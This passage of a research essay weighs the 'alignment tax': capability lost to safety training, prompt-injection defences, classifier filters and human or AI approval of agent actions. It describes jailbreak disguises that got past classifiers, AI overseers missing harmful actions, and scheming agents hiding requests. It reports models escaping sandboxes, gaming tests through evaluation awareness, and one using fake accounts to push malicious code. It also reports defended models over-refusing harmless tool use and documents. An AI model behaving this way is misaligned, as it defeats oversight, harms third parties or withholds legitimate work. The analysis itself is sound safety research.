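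The loss in capability varied widely between two other models of the same size. One, which DeepSeek had trained on the output of its own larger system, lost only 1 point on the science test after training on reasoned refusals. Huang and colleagues suspect the loss was small because the refusals also came from a DeepSeek model and so resembled what this model already wrote. But its rate of harmful answers fell only from 50.7% to 42.1%. The other, LIMO, lost 8 points and became very slightly more harmful.

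Huang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off between safety and capability seems unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the safety tax as a loss of capability that "inevitably" happens. The evidence doesn't support a claim that strong, because the training set in Huang and colleagues' experiment contained only harmful questions, with no ordinary tasks mixed in to preserve the model's other skills. OpenAI had shown three years earlier that such mixing helps. The experiment is good evidence that crude refusal training can do serious damage, but rather weak evidence about how much capability a competent developer has to give up.

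Other researchers have since tried safety training methods meant to preserve more of a model's capability. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes one that freezes the parameters most important for reasoning and trains the rest for safety. *SAVeR$^2$* trains on moderately difficult examples and uses rewards that a program can verify.

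### Keeping safety training out of the way

Two recent methods use geometry to stop safety training from overwriting other skills. Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, work with the matrices of weights inside the model. Let W be one of these matrices, and let the columns of K be the inputs that reach it during general tasks. The outputs are then WK. Safety training changes W to W + Δ. If ΔK = 0, then

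(W + Δ)K = WK + ΔK = WK,

so the layer treats general tasks exactly as it did before.

As a toy example, suppose each input is two numbers, and the second is always zero in general tasks. Safety training can then change the layer's response to the second number by any amount without affecting those tasks. Real inputs use almost every direction at least a little, so the method counts a direction as free if general tasks hardly use it. It estimates this from 1,000 examples of common sense, maths and programming, so it protects similar abilities but perhaps not others.

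In one comparison, ordinary training on safety preferences reduced Llama 3 8B's score on school maths problems from 75.4% to 62.6%, while training with a new method raised it slightly, to 76.4%. The new method also cut the share of harmful requests that succeeded on a test called HarmBench from 7.5% to 0.2%, while ordinary training cut it only to 5.7%. For Qwen2.5 7B, ordinary training lowered the maths score by only 1 point, but successful attacks rose from 13.8% to 18.3%. The new method reduced them to 0.5% with no loss in maths. Across all the general tests, most losses from the new method were below 1 point, and the largest was about 3 points, in Llama's ability to follow instructions.

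Some of the trade-off remains. When Niu and colleagues estimated the protected directions from more examples, the models kept more of their general ability but became less safe, because fewer directions were left for safety training.

Sun and colleagues apply a similar idea to the gradient, the direction in which each training step would push the parameters. They estimate which directions affect general abilities and remove the part of the safety gradient that lies along them. If the safety gradient is (3, 4) and general ability depends only on the first coordinate, the model moves along (0, 4). Sun and colleagues re-estimate these directions every few steps because the directions shift as the model changes.

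The results were good for one model and mixed for the other. Qwen2.5 7B scored 64.3 on following instructions before safety training, 51.9 after ordinary safety training and 64.0 with the new method, which left it about as safe as ordinary training did. But its score on a broad test of knowledge fell from 73.5 to 70.6, a slightly larger drop than under ordinary training. Llama 3.1 8B's score on following instructions fell from 67.3 to 43.3 after ordinary safety training and was only 57.7 with the new method. It also did worse on two of the four safety tests, scoring 45.8 instead of 59.4 on one and 94.5 instead of 99.9 on the other.

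The method protects only the abilities that its reference examples cover. When the examples covered helpfulness but not truthfulness, Qwen2.5 recovered very little of its lost accuracy on short factual questions. Adding examples about truthfulness restored that accuracy. Researchers who claim to have eliminated the capability loss from safety training may therefore have missed losses in abilities they didn't test.

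### Agents that carry out several steps

Attackers can hide instructions in the emails or web pages that an AI agent reads, which is known as prompt injection. Developers can train models to ignore such instructions. In *The Autonomy Tax*, Li and Zhao (2026) tested how this training affects agents on 97 tasks involving office work, banking, travel and messaging. They applied two training methods, StruQ and SecAlign, to two small models.

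| Model | Defence | Valid first action | Finished before the ten-step limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | None | 96.9% | 86.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | StruQ | 22.7% | 80.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | SecAlign | 52.6% | 63.9% |
| Mistral 7B | None | 97.9% | 50.5% |
| Mistral 7B | StruQ | 23.7% | 14.4% |
| Mistral 7B | SecAlign | 53.6% | 1.0% |

At the first step, the agent has seen only its instructions and a harmless task. Even so, the models trained with SecAlign refused to use their tools nearly half the time, and those trained with StruQ mostly produced commands that the software could not read. When prompted to try again, Llama with StruQ usually recovered, but Mistral often repeated the same mistake until it ran out of steps, which a single-step test would not have shown.

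The training also failed to protect against subtler attacks. Li and Zhao wrote 289 attacks that avoided the obvious warning words. Llama 3 8B refused 82.7% of them without the defence, but only 26.7% after SecAlign training. The trained model also refused a quarter of harmless technical documents, whereas the undefended model had refused none. The models had apparently learned to react to suspicious phrases rather than to recognise attacks. On these tests, a developer who dropped such a defence would gain capability without giving up any safety, so the capability lost to it is weak evidence of how much safety requires developers to give up.

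Meta's official version of SecAlign did far better, finishing 85.6% of the tasks, 1 point below the undefended Llama 3 8B. Meta built it on the newer Llama 3.1 8B, so the comparison is inexact, but it still suggests that the collapse came from particular training methods. However, this version refused 68.0% of the subtle attacks, while its own undefended base model refused 79.6%.

The same two researchers argue in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (Li and Zhao, 2026) that refusal training is the wrong tool for agents. A command to delete a user's account may be routine or disastrous, depending on whether the owner authorised it, and this can't be determined from the command alone. They would give each agent only the permissions its task requires and have a separate program check every action against them. Developers could then drop the defence training that harms capability and recover what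 was lost. The proposal is sensible, and ordinary computer security has long worked this way. But they do not measure how much capability it would recover, and they list the delay from such checks and the number of legitimate actions wrongly blocked as open problems.

### Filters around the model

A developer can also filter a model's inputs and outputs without changing the model itself. Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are smaller AI models that check users' prompts and the main model's answers, and block exchanges that would help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They are mainly meant to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. The main model keeps all of its abilities, so the drawbacks are extra computing and refused requests.

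*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the first version of its classifiers added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model. A company with thin margins would notice a computing bill almost a quarter larger. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations.

A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, described a system that needed much less compute. Their first step was a new classifier that read each answer together with the question, because attackers had been getting past the first version by having the model disguise its answers, for example by calling chemicals "food flavorings". This classifier used about 50% more compute than the old arrangement but roughly halved the rate at which testers found serious weaknesses.

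They then reduced the computing overhead in two stages. First, a small classifier screened every exchange and passed only the suspicious ones, about a tenth, to a larger classifier. Together with more efficient software and newer models, this cut the computing needed by a factor of 5.4. Next, they replaced the small classifier with a probe, a simple formula applied to the main model's internal activity. The model computes that activity anyway, so reading it adds almost no work. The final system used less than a fortieth of the computing of the most demanding version. If the 2025 figure is a fair starting point, the overhead went from 24% to about 36% and then to roughly 1%. This calculation is rough because the classifiers were guarding different models.

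In a trial on real traffic, the final system flagged one in 2,000 requests (0.05%). Some of the flagged users presumably did want help with weapons, so the share of innocent people it would turn away is even lower. Protection did not suffer, since in more than 1,700 hours of trying, no tester found a single method that drew fully detailed answers to all eight forbidden questions.

Attackers who used disguises to evade the first classifiers also got a less capable model. When Cunningham and colleagues had Claude Opus 4 answer science questions using two of these disguises, its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and to 32.3% with the other.

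These are probably the most encouraging figures available, because they come from a system designed for commercial use and the overhead fell as the protection improved. But the filter covers a narrow subject that very few customers ask about. A filter that checked whether each step of an agent's work served its owner's interests would have to process far more material and detect much less obvious problems.

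### Training against deception and power-seeking

Refusing to help with a weapon is different from accepting correction. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) study something closer to the kind of control needed for a superintelligence. They suspected that models learn to misbehave partly from training on text about AI systems that misbehave, in fiction and in AI safety research. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, changing only the training text about AI.

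The researchers tested the models with 4,174 questions that each describe a situation and offer two actions. In one, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to its own. Other questions concern deception, gaining power and avoiding shutdown. A model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 45% of the time on the main set of questions. When about 1% of the training text consisted of invented documents about AI systems behaving well in such situations, the rate fell to 9%. On questions for which the researchers had written no documents, the rate fell from 40% to 6%. Removing most discussion of AI from the training text lowered the rate on the main set only to 31%.

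Most of the benefit remained after later training. All the models went through the same instruction and safety training, and were tested with a prompt telling them to be helpful, honest and harmless. The ordinary model still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the other model.

When the documents were included throughout training, the average score on seven tests of general ability fell from 49% to 45%. The score on easy science questions fell from 85% to 74%, but the ability to follow instructions did not change. When the researchers added the documents only near the end, the average fell to 47%. Training such a model takes about 20,000 hours on a high-end chip, so the researchers trained each version only once and cannot tell how much of a 2-point difference is chance.

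This is a small loss of capability for a large change in the answers. But a small model choosing between two written options loses nothing by picking the safe one, and it may have learned only which option an AI in a story would choose.

### Development costs

Safety training has usually taken little computing compared with the original training of a model. OpenAI used 60 petaflop/s-days (a unit of total computing) to train the largest InstructGPT on ratings, about 1.6% of the 3,640 it used to train GPT-3. The refusal training that badly damaged s1.1-32B took 10 to 15 minutes on eight chips.

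Protecting a model's other abilities makes safety training take longer. In one of Sun and colleagues' experiments, ordinary safety training took 1 hour 49 minutes and their method took 2 hours 56 minutes, an increase of 61%. The older method of mixing in general examples took 4 hours 5 minutes. These increases are large in percentage terms, but safety training is a small part of a model's total training. The null-space method added about 5% to the time for each step with Llama and 8% with Qwen2.5, compared with the same training without protection.

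Labour may well matter more than computing. The 1,700 hours that testers spent attacking Anthropic's filters are more than 40 working weeks for one person, not including the time of the researchers who designed the filters. The effect on a release date is harder to infer, because many testers can work at once, while a serious flaw found late may delay the whole release. We therefore can't use these figures to test Yudkowsky's guess that a careful project would need 50% more time or two more years.

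| Type of tax | Safety measure | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| Performance (test scores) | Refusal training of s1.1-32B (Huang and colleagues) | 7 to 31 points |
| Performance (test scores) | Null-space method (Niu and colleagues) | Mostly under 1 point, at most about 3 |
| Performance (test scores) | Orthogonal gradients, following instructions (Sun and colleagues) | 0.4 points for Qwen2.5, 9.6 for Llama 3.1 |
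| Performance (test scores) | Alignment pretraining (Tice and colleagues) | 2 to 4 points |
| Performance (tasks finished) | StruQ and SecAlign training (Li and Zhao) | 6 to 50 points |
| Performance (requests refused) | First and later classifiers (*Constitutional Classifiers*; Cunningham and colleagues) | 0.38%, then 0.05% |
| Performance (extra computing) | First and later classifiers (the same two papers) | 23.7%, then roughly 1% |
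| Development (computing) | InstructGPT's training on ratings | 1.6% of the computing for GPT-3 |
| Development (training time) | Orthogonal gradients (Sun and colleagues) | 61% more than ordinary safety training |

The wide range comes mostly from differences in method. The largest losses came from simple training recipes applied to small or medium-sized open models, and in several cases another recipe achieved similar or better safety with much less loss. A developer in a close contest would have good reason to use the better recipe. Whether the remaining loss of a few points shrinks or grows in larger models is a separate question.

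Nearly all of these results measure the capability lost when models are made to refuse harmful requests or ignore an attacker's instructions. A correctable superintelligence would also have to stop when told to, even halfway through valuable work, and leave its overseers' controls alone when they got in its way. School maths scores after refusal training are almost no guide to how much less it would achieve as a result. To measure this, researchers would need tasks in which accepting correction means achieving less, like the grid games in which Thornley's shutdownable agents could miss up to half of the coins.

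## How much speed is lost when humans must approve what an AI does?

The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) that people might lose effective control of their machines because humans act too slowly. By the time a driver sees a wall and reacts, the car may already have hit it. Wiener thought people might eventually understand anything a machine did, but perhaps only long after it had finished. He wanted human understanding to keep pace with the machine. The alternative is to make the machine wait for human approval, which preserves control but gives an advantage to any rival whose machine doesn't wait.

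Suppose an AI does a job in 100 steps of one second each, and after every 20 steps it stops while a person spends 60 seconds reviewing the work. The five reviews take 300 seconds, so the job takes 400 seconds instead of 100. Now suppose the AI becomes ten times faster. Its own work takes only 10 seconds, but the reviews still take 300, so the job takes 310 seconds instead of 10. The reviews now make the job take 31 times as long, up from 4 times.

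If each step takes s seconds and a review of R seconds follows every n steps, then

slowdown = 1 + R / (n × s).

As the AI gets faster, its working time s shrinks, and the slowdown from human approval grows almost in proportion to the AI's speed. Even an infinitely fast AI would need 300 seconds for this job, because the approvals would still take that long. This is an example of Amdahl's law, which says that the part of a job that nobody can speed up limits the speed of the whole.

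*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) applies the law to GDPval, OpenAI's collection of professional tasks. OpenAI had announced that leading models could do these tasks roughly 100 times faster than experts. But if an expert reviews every piece of work, the reviewing time alone limits the speedup from GPT-5, a 2025 model, to 3.6 times. If the expert also redoes the work that fails, the speedup is only 1.12 to 1.39 times. A better model would fail less often, but the speedup could not exceed 3.6 times unless the reviews became shorter.

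### Fewer and larger approvals

The obvious remedy is to let each approval cover more work. For the faster AI, the results look like this:

| How the person reviews the 100 steps | Review time | Total time | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| After every 20 steps, for 60 seconds | 300 s | 310 s | 31 times |
| After every 50 steps, for 60 seconds | 120 s | 130 s | 13 times |
| Once, for 60 seconds | 60 s | 70 s | 7 times |
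| Once, for 300 seconds | 300 s | 310 s | 31 times |

Reviewing many steps at once saves time only because the reviewer spends 0.6 seconds on each step instead of 3, so she saves nothing if she reads as carefully as before. Approving more work at once is a real improvement when the result is easier to check than the steps that led to it, as when an engineer can test a finished program without reading every line.

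A more reliable AI also needs less checking. In Lijo's model, a reviewer takes five minutes on average to find an error if there is one, and ten minutes to fix it. An error she misses takes 600 minutes to deal with later. Checking is worthwhile only if more than 5/(600 − 10), or about 0.85%, of the AI's drafts contain an error. She should spend about 12 minutes on each draft if 10% are faulty, but less than a minute if 1% are. On such work, the delay from checking could disappear as AI improves.

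The calculation is much less favourable when the stakes are high. If a missed error wasted a million minutes, the reviewer could safely stop checking only if fewer than about five drafts in a million were faulty. To be 95% confident of that, she would need to audit roughly 600,000 drafts and find no faults. The model also treats errors as accidents, but an AI that was hiding something could behave perfectly throughout the audit.

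When jobs are independent of each other, a developer can recover most of the lost output by hiring more reviewers. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) points to Gustafson's law, the standard reply to Amdahl's law. It holds that extra computing power can do more work in the same time, instead of the same work faster. Without reviews, the fast AI in the example would finish 360 jobs an hour. With reviews, it could still finish 360 if it switched to another job whenever it had to wait, but the reviews would keep 30 people busy full time. Each customer would wait about five minutes, and the developer's main disadvantage would be paying 30 salaries.

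Money can't solve the problem when an opponent acts during the delay. An anti-ship missile flying just below the speed of sound covers about 300 metres a second. If a ship's last defence is a gun with a range of 1.5 kilometres, the gun has five seconds to hit the missile, and a 60-second review would end long after the missile struck. For this reason, once the crew has put the US Navy's Phalanx gun in automatic mode, it can detect, track and fire at missiles without their approval for each shot. The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 specifically provides for operator-supervised weapons of this kind, which defend ships and bases against attacks too sudden or too numerous for people to handle one by one.

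### Does a person in the loop improve the work?

The delay might be worth accepting if the person made the work better. Chess has the longest record of whether people do. In "freestyle" tournaments from 2005 to 2008, players could use any computer help they liked. *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh, 2024) reports that teams of people and programs did better than the best people or the best programs playing alone, even though the programs were already superhuman.

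The evidence on move quality is more mixed. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* used a later, stronger program to judge the teams' games and those of computers from the same years. Of the 100 performances that most often matched the later program's choices, 85 came from the teams. But the teams did slightly worse than the computers on two measures of how large the errors were.

Whatever advantage people had then has almost vanished. In correspondence chess, where players have days to think and may consult programs, Jon Edwards won the 32nd world championship with just two more wins than losses. One of his wins came from a clerical error (Edwards, *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, 2023). In many correspondence tournaments, about 98% of games now end in a draw (Nickel, *Not all draws are the same*, 2025). The draws suggest that even very strong players can rarely find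 anything the programs have missed. They don't prove that people make the programs worse, since both sides have a person and a program.

*What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (Ciancarini and Pareschi, 2026) concludes more generally that once an AI is much better than people at a particular decision, a person has fewer chances to improve its choice but can still make it worse. The paper adds that people may remain useful in other ways, such as choosing and tuning the programs.

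Experiments outside chess show much the same pattern. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled about a hundred experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI. On average, people with AI help did worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that in these experiments the combination gained 0.46 standard deviations when the person was better than the AI, and lost 0.54 when the AI was better.

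Newer models have not reversed this. For *AutoAnalysis* (2026), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone had AI agents find and read studies of generative AI, and the agents accepted 420 papers. People with AI help outperformed people without it by 0.53 standard deviations. But in the much smaller set of comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people working with AI did worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone, by 0.35 standard deviations. Combinations did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task, although the analysis can't show that dividing the work caused the improvement.

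The medical study *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) shows one way the loss happens. In it, 101 American doctors wrote treatment plans for cases based on questions that general practitioners had sent to specialists. Doctors who could consult the model GPT-5.4 wrote better plans than those who couldn't, but worse plans than the leading models wrote alone. They often left out good recommendations that GPT-5.4 had shown them. If they had included all its recommendations, their plans would have been better than both the ones they actually wrote and the model's. The doctors evidently knew things that the model had missed, but leaving out its advice hurt their plans more than that knowledge helped.

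People can sometimes improve an AI's results even when they are less accurate than the AI. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people on their own answered 55.5% of questions correctly and GPT-4o answered 71%, but people working with GPT-4o did better than GPT-4o alone. GPT-4o is an old model, and people may have less to add to the answers of a much stronger one.

Most of these experiments measure how well people and AI do ordinary tasks together, but an approver's job is to stop the rare action that would be disastrous. An approver who made an AI's everyday decisions slightly worse could still be well worth having if she prevented one catastrophe. The value of approval therefore depends largely on whether people notice the rare dangerous request.

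### What users of coding agents approve

Coding agents are AI systems that write and run software for a user, and many ask permission before running a command that might do damage. Users of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, approve 97% of these requests, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Little follows from that figure alone, because most of the requests are harmless and users should approve them.

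Anthropic had a research firm hire 1,053 paid testers and replace one approval request in each session with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. They caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than real users, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in showing that its customers don't need these requests. But even if testers had caught three times as many of the dangerous commands, they would have missed most of them.

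People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents before starting work. Some of those rejections are presumably about taste rather than danger, but users are clearly reading the plans. This is a good reason to prefer a few substantial approvals to many small ones, besides the time it saves.

Many users have stopped approving each step. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that newer users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for users with 750 sessions of experience. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners. They seem to have moved from approving each action to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. Watching is practical for the median turn, which lasts 45 seconds, but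 much harder for the longest turns, which last over 45 minutes.

Developers have responded by giving the approver's job to another AI. In OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, the main agent works inside a sandbox, a restricted area where it can read and edit files but cannot reach the internet. When it wants to do something outside, a second agent decides whether to allow it. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI:

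| What happened | Number of actions |
|---|---|
| Stayed inside the sandbox, with no review | 9,280 |
| Reviewed and approved by the second agent | 713 |
| Rejected, after which Codex found a safer way | 4 |
| Rejected, after which Codex stopped and asked the user | 3 |

Under the old arrangement, Codex would have stopped to ask a person for approval 720 times. At ten seconds each, the answers would have taken two hours, compared with half a minute for the three requests that remained.

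Anthropic made a similar system, called auto mode, the default for most individual users and teams in August 2026. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the human testers had seen. At businesses that adopted it, people using auto mode completed about 25% more pull requests, which are sets of code changes submitted for others to accept. If manual approval caused the whole difference, it had been reducing their output by a fifth. The true loss may be smaller, because the most productive programmers may have switched first.

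A loss of one-fifth is much smaller than a 31-fold slowdown because the approvals delayed only part of the programmers' work. Programmers also spend time deciding what to build and reading the finished code. As agents take over more of these other tasks, the same approvals would delay a larger share of the job.

### Faster forms of oversight

Other forms of oversight take much less time than approving every batch of work, but each provides less assurance. The table applies them to the faster AI from the example, which would finish its 100 steps in 10 seconds without human checks.

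| Form of oversight | Average time for the job | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Approval after every 20 steps | 310 s | Close attention, if most requests are harmless |
| Approval only for irreversible acts | 58 s | A check on acts wrongly classed as reversible |
| AI overseer, with a person for hard cases | 19 s | Independent human judgement of most actions |
| Limits set beforehand | 10 s, plus the time to set them | Judgement of anything inside the limits |
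| Review afterwards | 10 s | The chance to prevent harm |

The estimate for irreversible acts assumes that they make up 0.8% of actions, the share Anthropic found among nearly a million actions by its customers' agents, and that each approval takes 60 seconds, as before. The estimate for an AI overseer uses the proportions in OpenAI's illustration and assumes that each automatic check takes one second.

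Requiring human approval only for irreversible acts saves the reviewer's attention for cases where a mistake would be permanent. At present, though, another AI usually has to identify those cases in advance. Anthropic's 0.8% figure, for example, relies on Claude's judgement. Some harm is also hard to see in any one step. An agent could make a hundred small changes, each easy to undo, that together left a company dependent on a system nobody understood.

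Reviewing work afterwards doesn't slow the AI. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the agent may edit files inside a project without a check, because programmers keep earlier versions and can restore them. This works well for text but badly for a leaked password, which can't be made secret again. Review can also come too late. In Wiener's example, a machine runs a bottle factory for maximum output, and the owner might go bankrupt from unsaleable bottles before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

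Late reviews can also pile up. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives the limit as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of items, L the time each review needs and C the reviewers' total time. Reviewing 10,000 actions a day at one minute each would take 21 people working eight-hour days. A company with only seven reviewers would have to skip two-thirds of the actions or spend 20 seconds on each. Reviewers who are short of time tend to check less carefully. Patent examiners with less time for each application, for example, search less and grant more patents, and those patents are weaker on average.

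If people set limits beforehand, they decide once and the AI can act at full speed within those limits. A company might give an agent a budget of $500 and access to one folder, much as a ship's crew decides when its gun may fire automatically. The limits guarantee only what they specify, so the agent can't spend more than $500 but may still spend it badly. Tight limits also bring back the restrictions on capability that made control a disadvantage in the first place.

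An AI overseer can check actions at close to the speed of the system it oversees, but it makes mistakes. In Anthropic's first test of auto mode on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, the overseer missed 17%. In most of the missed cases that Anthropic examined, it had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. A request to "clean up" code, for instance, is not permission to overwrite its history. The overseer wrongly blocked only 0.4% of ordinary actions, so it caused little delay.

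Two AI systems may also share blind spots. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) tested people and models on judgements about AI safety. Small groups of people were right 62.5% of the time and the main model 65.3%, but they made different mistakes. Always picking the right answer when either had it would have raised accuracy to about 78%. Pairing two AI models would have reached only 74.9%, because their errors overlapped more. People also corrected a relatively large share of the model's errors on questions about deceptive alignment, where an AI pretends to share its developers' goals. Removing people from oversight may therefore lose useful corrections even when an AI scores higher on average, although the study found no method of choosing between the answers that captured much of this potential gain.

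An overseer can also trust the system it checks too much. In an experiment by Lijo, one AI checked briefs that another had written from company accounts. When Lijo told the checker that the writer made only a tenth of its actual errors, the checker verified seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it had the true error rate.

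These are failures of honest systems. Trębacz and colleagues warn that their reviewer does not protect against scheming, in which an AI deliberately hides what it is trying to do. A scheming agent could make a harmful request look harmless, or do its damage inside the sandbox, which the reviewer does not monitor. It might also be too capable for its overseer to understand. A human approver would face the same difficulties with less time and a shorter attention span, but would be unlikely to share the agent's flaws. Anthropic still advises people to review Claude's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to the systems that run live services.

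## When is the better controlled system also the more useful one?

A control that slows an AI can still make it more valuable, because people only give an AI work they trust it to do. Suppose an accounting firm is choosing between two AIs to pay its clients' bills. Every bill an AI pays without supervision saves $10 of an accountant's time, and every serious mistake costs the firm $5,000. The fast AI makes a serious mistake on one bill in 100. The careful AI checks each payment against the client's records, which costs $2 per bill, and makes a serious mistake on one bill in 1,000.

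| | Saving per bill | Expected cost of mistakes per bill | Net gain per bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast AI | $10 | $50 | −$40 |
| Careful AI | $8 | $5 | $3 |

The firm would be foolish to let the fast AI work alone. It could have an accountant approve every payment, but that would use up much of the time it hoped to save. But if a mistake cost only $100, the fast AI would earn the firm more, at $9 per bill compared with $7.90 for the careful one. Control is worth its cost when mistakes are expensive and the person choosing the AI has to pay for them.

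Better control has other commercial benefits. Customers waste less time on an AI that follows instructions closely. A developer with a good safety record may find it easier to hire researchers who worry about AI, or to get a regulator's permission to sell a product to hospitals.

One form of control can also replace a more burdensome one. For example, Anthropic's auto mode spares programmers from approving each command. It still adds a little delay and blocks some harmless actions, so a reckless rival with an unchecked agent could work slightly faster until something went wrong.

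### Negative taxes and windfalls

*The case for a negative alignment tax* proposes that alignment could make a system more capable, whereas most discussions of the alignment tax treat zero as the best possible result. Ideally, researchers would discover a technique that eliminated existential risk and also improved capability so much that no developer could compete without it. Even careless developers would then adopt it out of self-interest.

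The related term "alignment windfall" describes spending that a company expects will both help align powerful AI and raise its profits within about a year. One example is spending on Elicit, an AI research assistant that breaks a literature review into small steps. Its users stake their reputations on the results, so they want to see where each claim came from. The small steps help with this and also make the system easier to oversee.

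The main example of both ideas is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method OpenAI used to train InstructGPT on people's ratings. RLHF makes a model less likely to produce toxic or dangerous text, and the leading developers all adopted it, probably because it also made their products much better. It easily paid for itself, although Leike estimated that it accounted for 5% to 20% of the total cost of InstructGPT, counting salaries and payments to raters as well as computing.

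One reader of the essay objected that this uses the wrong baseline. Raters usually reward answers for being both helpful and harmless. If a developer told them to reward only helpfulness, the model would probably become more capable, since it would no longer refuse anything. RLHF therefore has a negative tax compared with a raw model that can barely follow instructions, but its harmlessness training may have a positive tax compared with a model trained only to be helpful. The second comparison matters more for a contest between developers, because a less constrained rival would sell a model trained only to be helpful, not a raw one.

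Another reader pointed out that alignment research could make AI more useful on average while safe superintelligence remained harder to build than the dangerous kind. The authors agreed and said they hoped for techniques in which safety and capability are inseparable. That is the right hope, but RLHF is not a convincing example of such a technique.

### A small model that people preferred to a large one

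InstructGPT is still some of the best evidence that a more controllable model can be more useful. In 2022, OpenAI had contractors compare models' answers to requests that its customers had submitted. The contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When the two models were the same size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples.

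The training also made the model more reliable. On tasks where the answer should use only information from a supplied text, such as summarising, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. For most customers, these improvements would easily outweigh the losses on standard tests.

OpenAI made both models and built one from the other, so its general competence can't explain the difference between them. The training almost certainly caused that difference.

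However, the training mainly made GPT-3 easier to direct. When researchers asked for toxic text, InstructGPT produced more of it than GPT-3 did. Obedience protects users from an AI that misunderstands them, but users can still direct an obedient AI to harm others. The comparison also did not test whether the model would accept correction or shutdown.

### Better at finding bugs and better behaved

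More recent evidence comes from Anthropic's Claude Mythos models, which are very good at finding security flaws in software. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 attempts, the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations. In one case, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), it used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code.

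Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released that November, seems to be much better behaved. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports results from two kinds of test. One measured how many of 1,829 published security flaws a model could rediscover. The other put models in deliberately weakened sandboxes and counted how often they used files or credentials from outside the sandbox.

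| Model | Flaws rediscovered | Scenarios in which it used something from outside the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | – | 39% |
| Opus 5.5 | 81.3% | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 89.6% | 3.1% |

Mythos 5.2 found roughly 150 more flaws than Opus 5.5, another Anthropic model, with no increase in violations. The large drop in violations is relative to Mythos 5, not Opus 5.5, which was already about as well behaved. Bug-finding seems to have improved within the Mythos series too, since an engineer at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, said that Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled the discovery results of version 5.1.

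A developer evidently doesn't have to accept a weaker model to get a better behaved one. But these figures don't show that better behaviour helped Mythos 5.2 find bugs, because Anthropic may have improved its behaviour and its bug-finding separately.

The behaviour may also have improved less than it appears, because Mythos 5.2 more often treats its situation as a test. In Anthropic's audits, an AI judge used readings of the model's internal activity to decide whether it had treated the situation as a test and let that affect a real choice. The judge found this in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 35% for Mythos 5.1, according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). The essay criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour. Anthropic and AISI had already disagreed about whether newer Claude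 models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised tests.

As a rough calculation, suppose that suspicion affected 43% of the sandbox scenarios as well, and always made Mythos 5.2 behave. All its violations would then have come from the other 57%, where the rate was 3.1/0.57, or 5.4%. Its overall rate without suspicion would be 5.4% if it behaved the same way in all the scenarios, or about 20% (3.1 + 0.43 × 39) if it behaved as badly in the suspicious cases as Mythos 5 did overall. Both figures are better than Mythos 5's 39%, but a customer might judge them very differently. The difference between them would be larger if sandbox tests aroused more suspicion than the audits did.

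What counts as a violation also matters. O’Rahilly and Kaviani (2026), in *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, describe an Anthropic test that gives models routine tasks in weakened sandboxes, where something outside the sandbox would help with the task. Recent Claude models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases, although they went on to misbehave far less often than earlier models.

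### The attack on Hugging Face

Poor control can also defeat the developer's own purposes. In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well several models could break into software. In the test, ExploitGym, each agent gets a program with a known flaw and must exploit it to retrieve a secret string. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to isolate them from one another and from the internet. It left out some of the safeguards it uses in its products because it wanted to know what the models could do.

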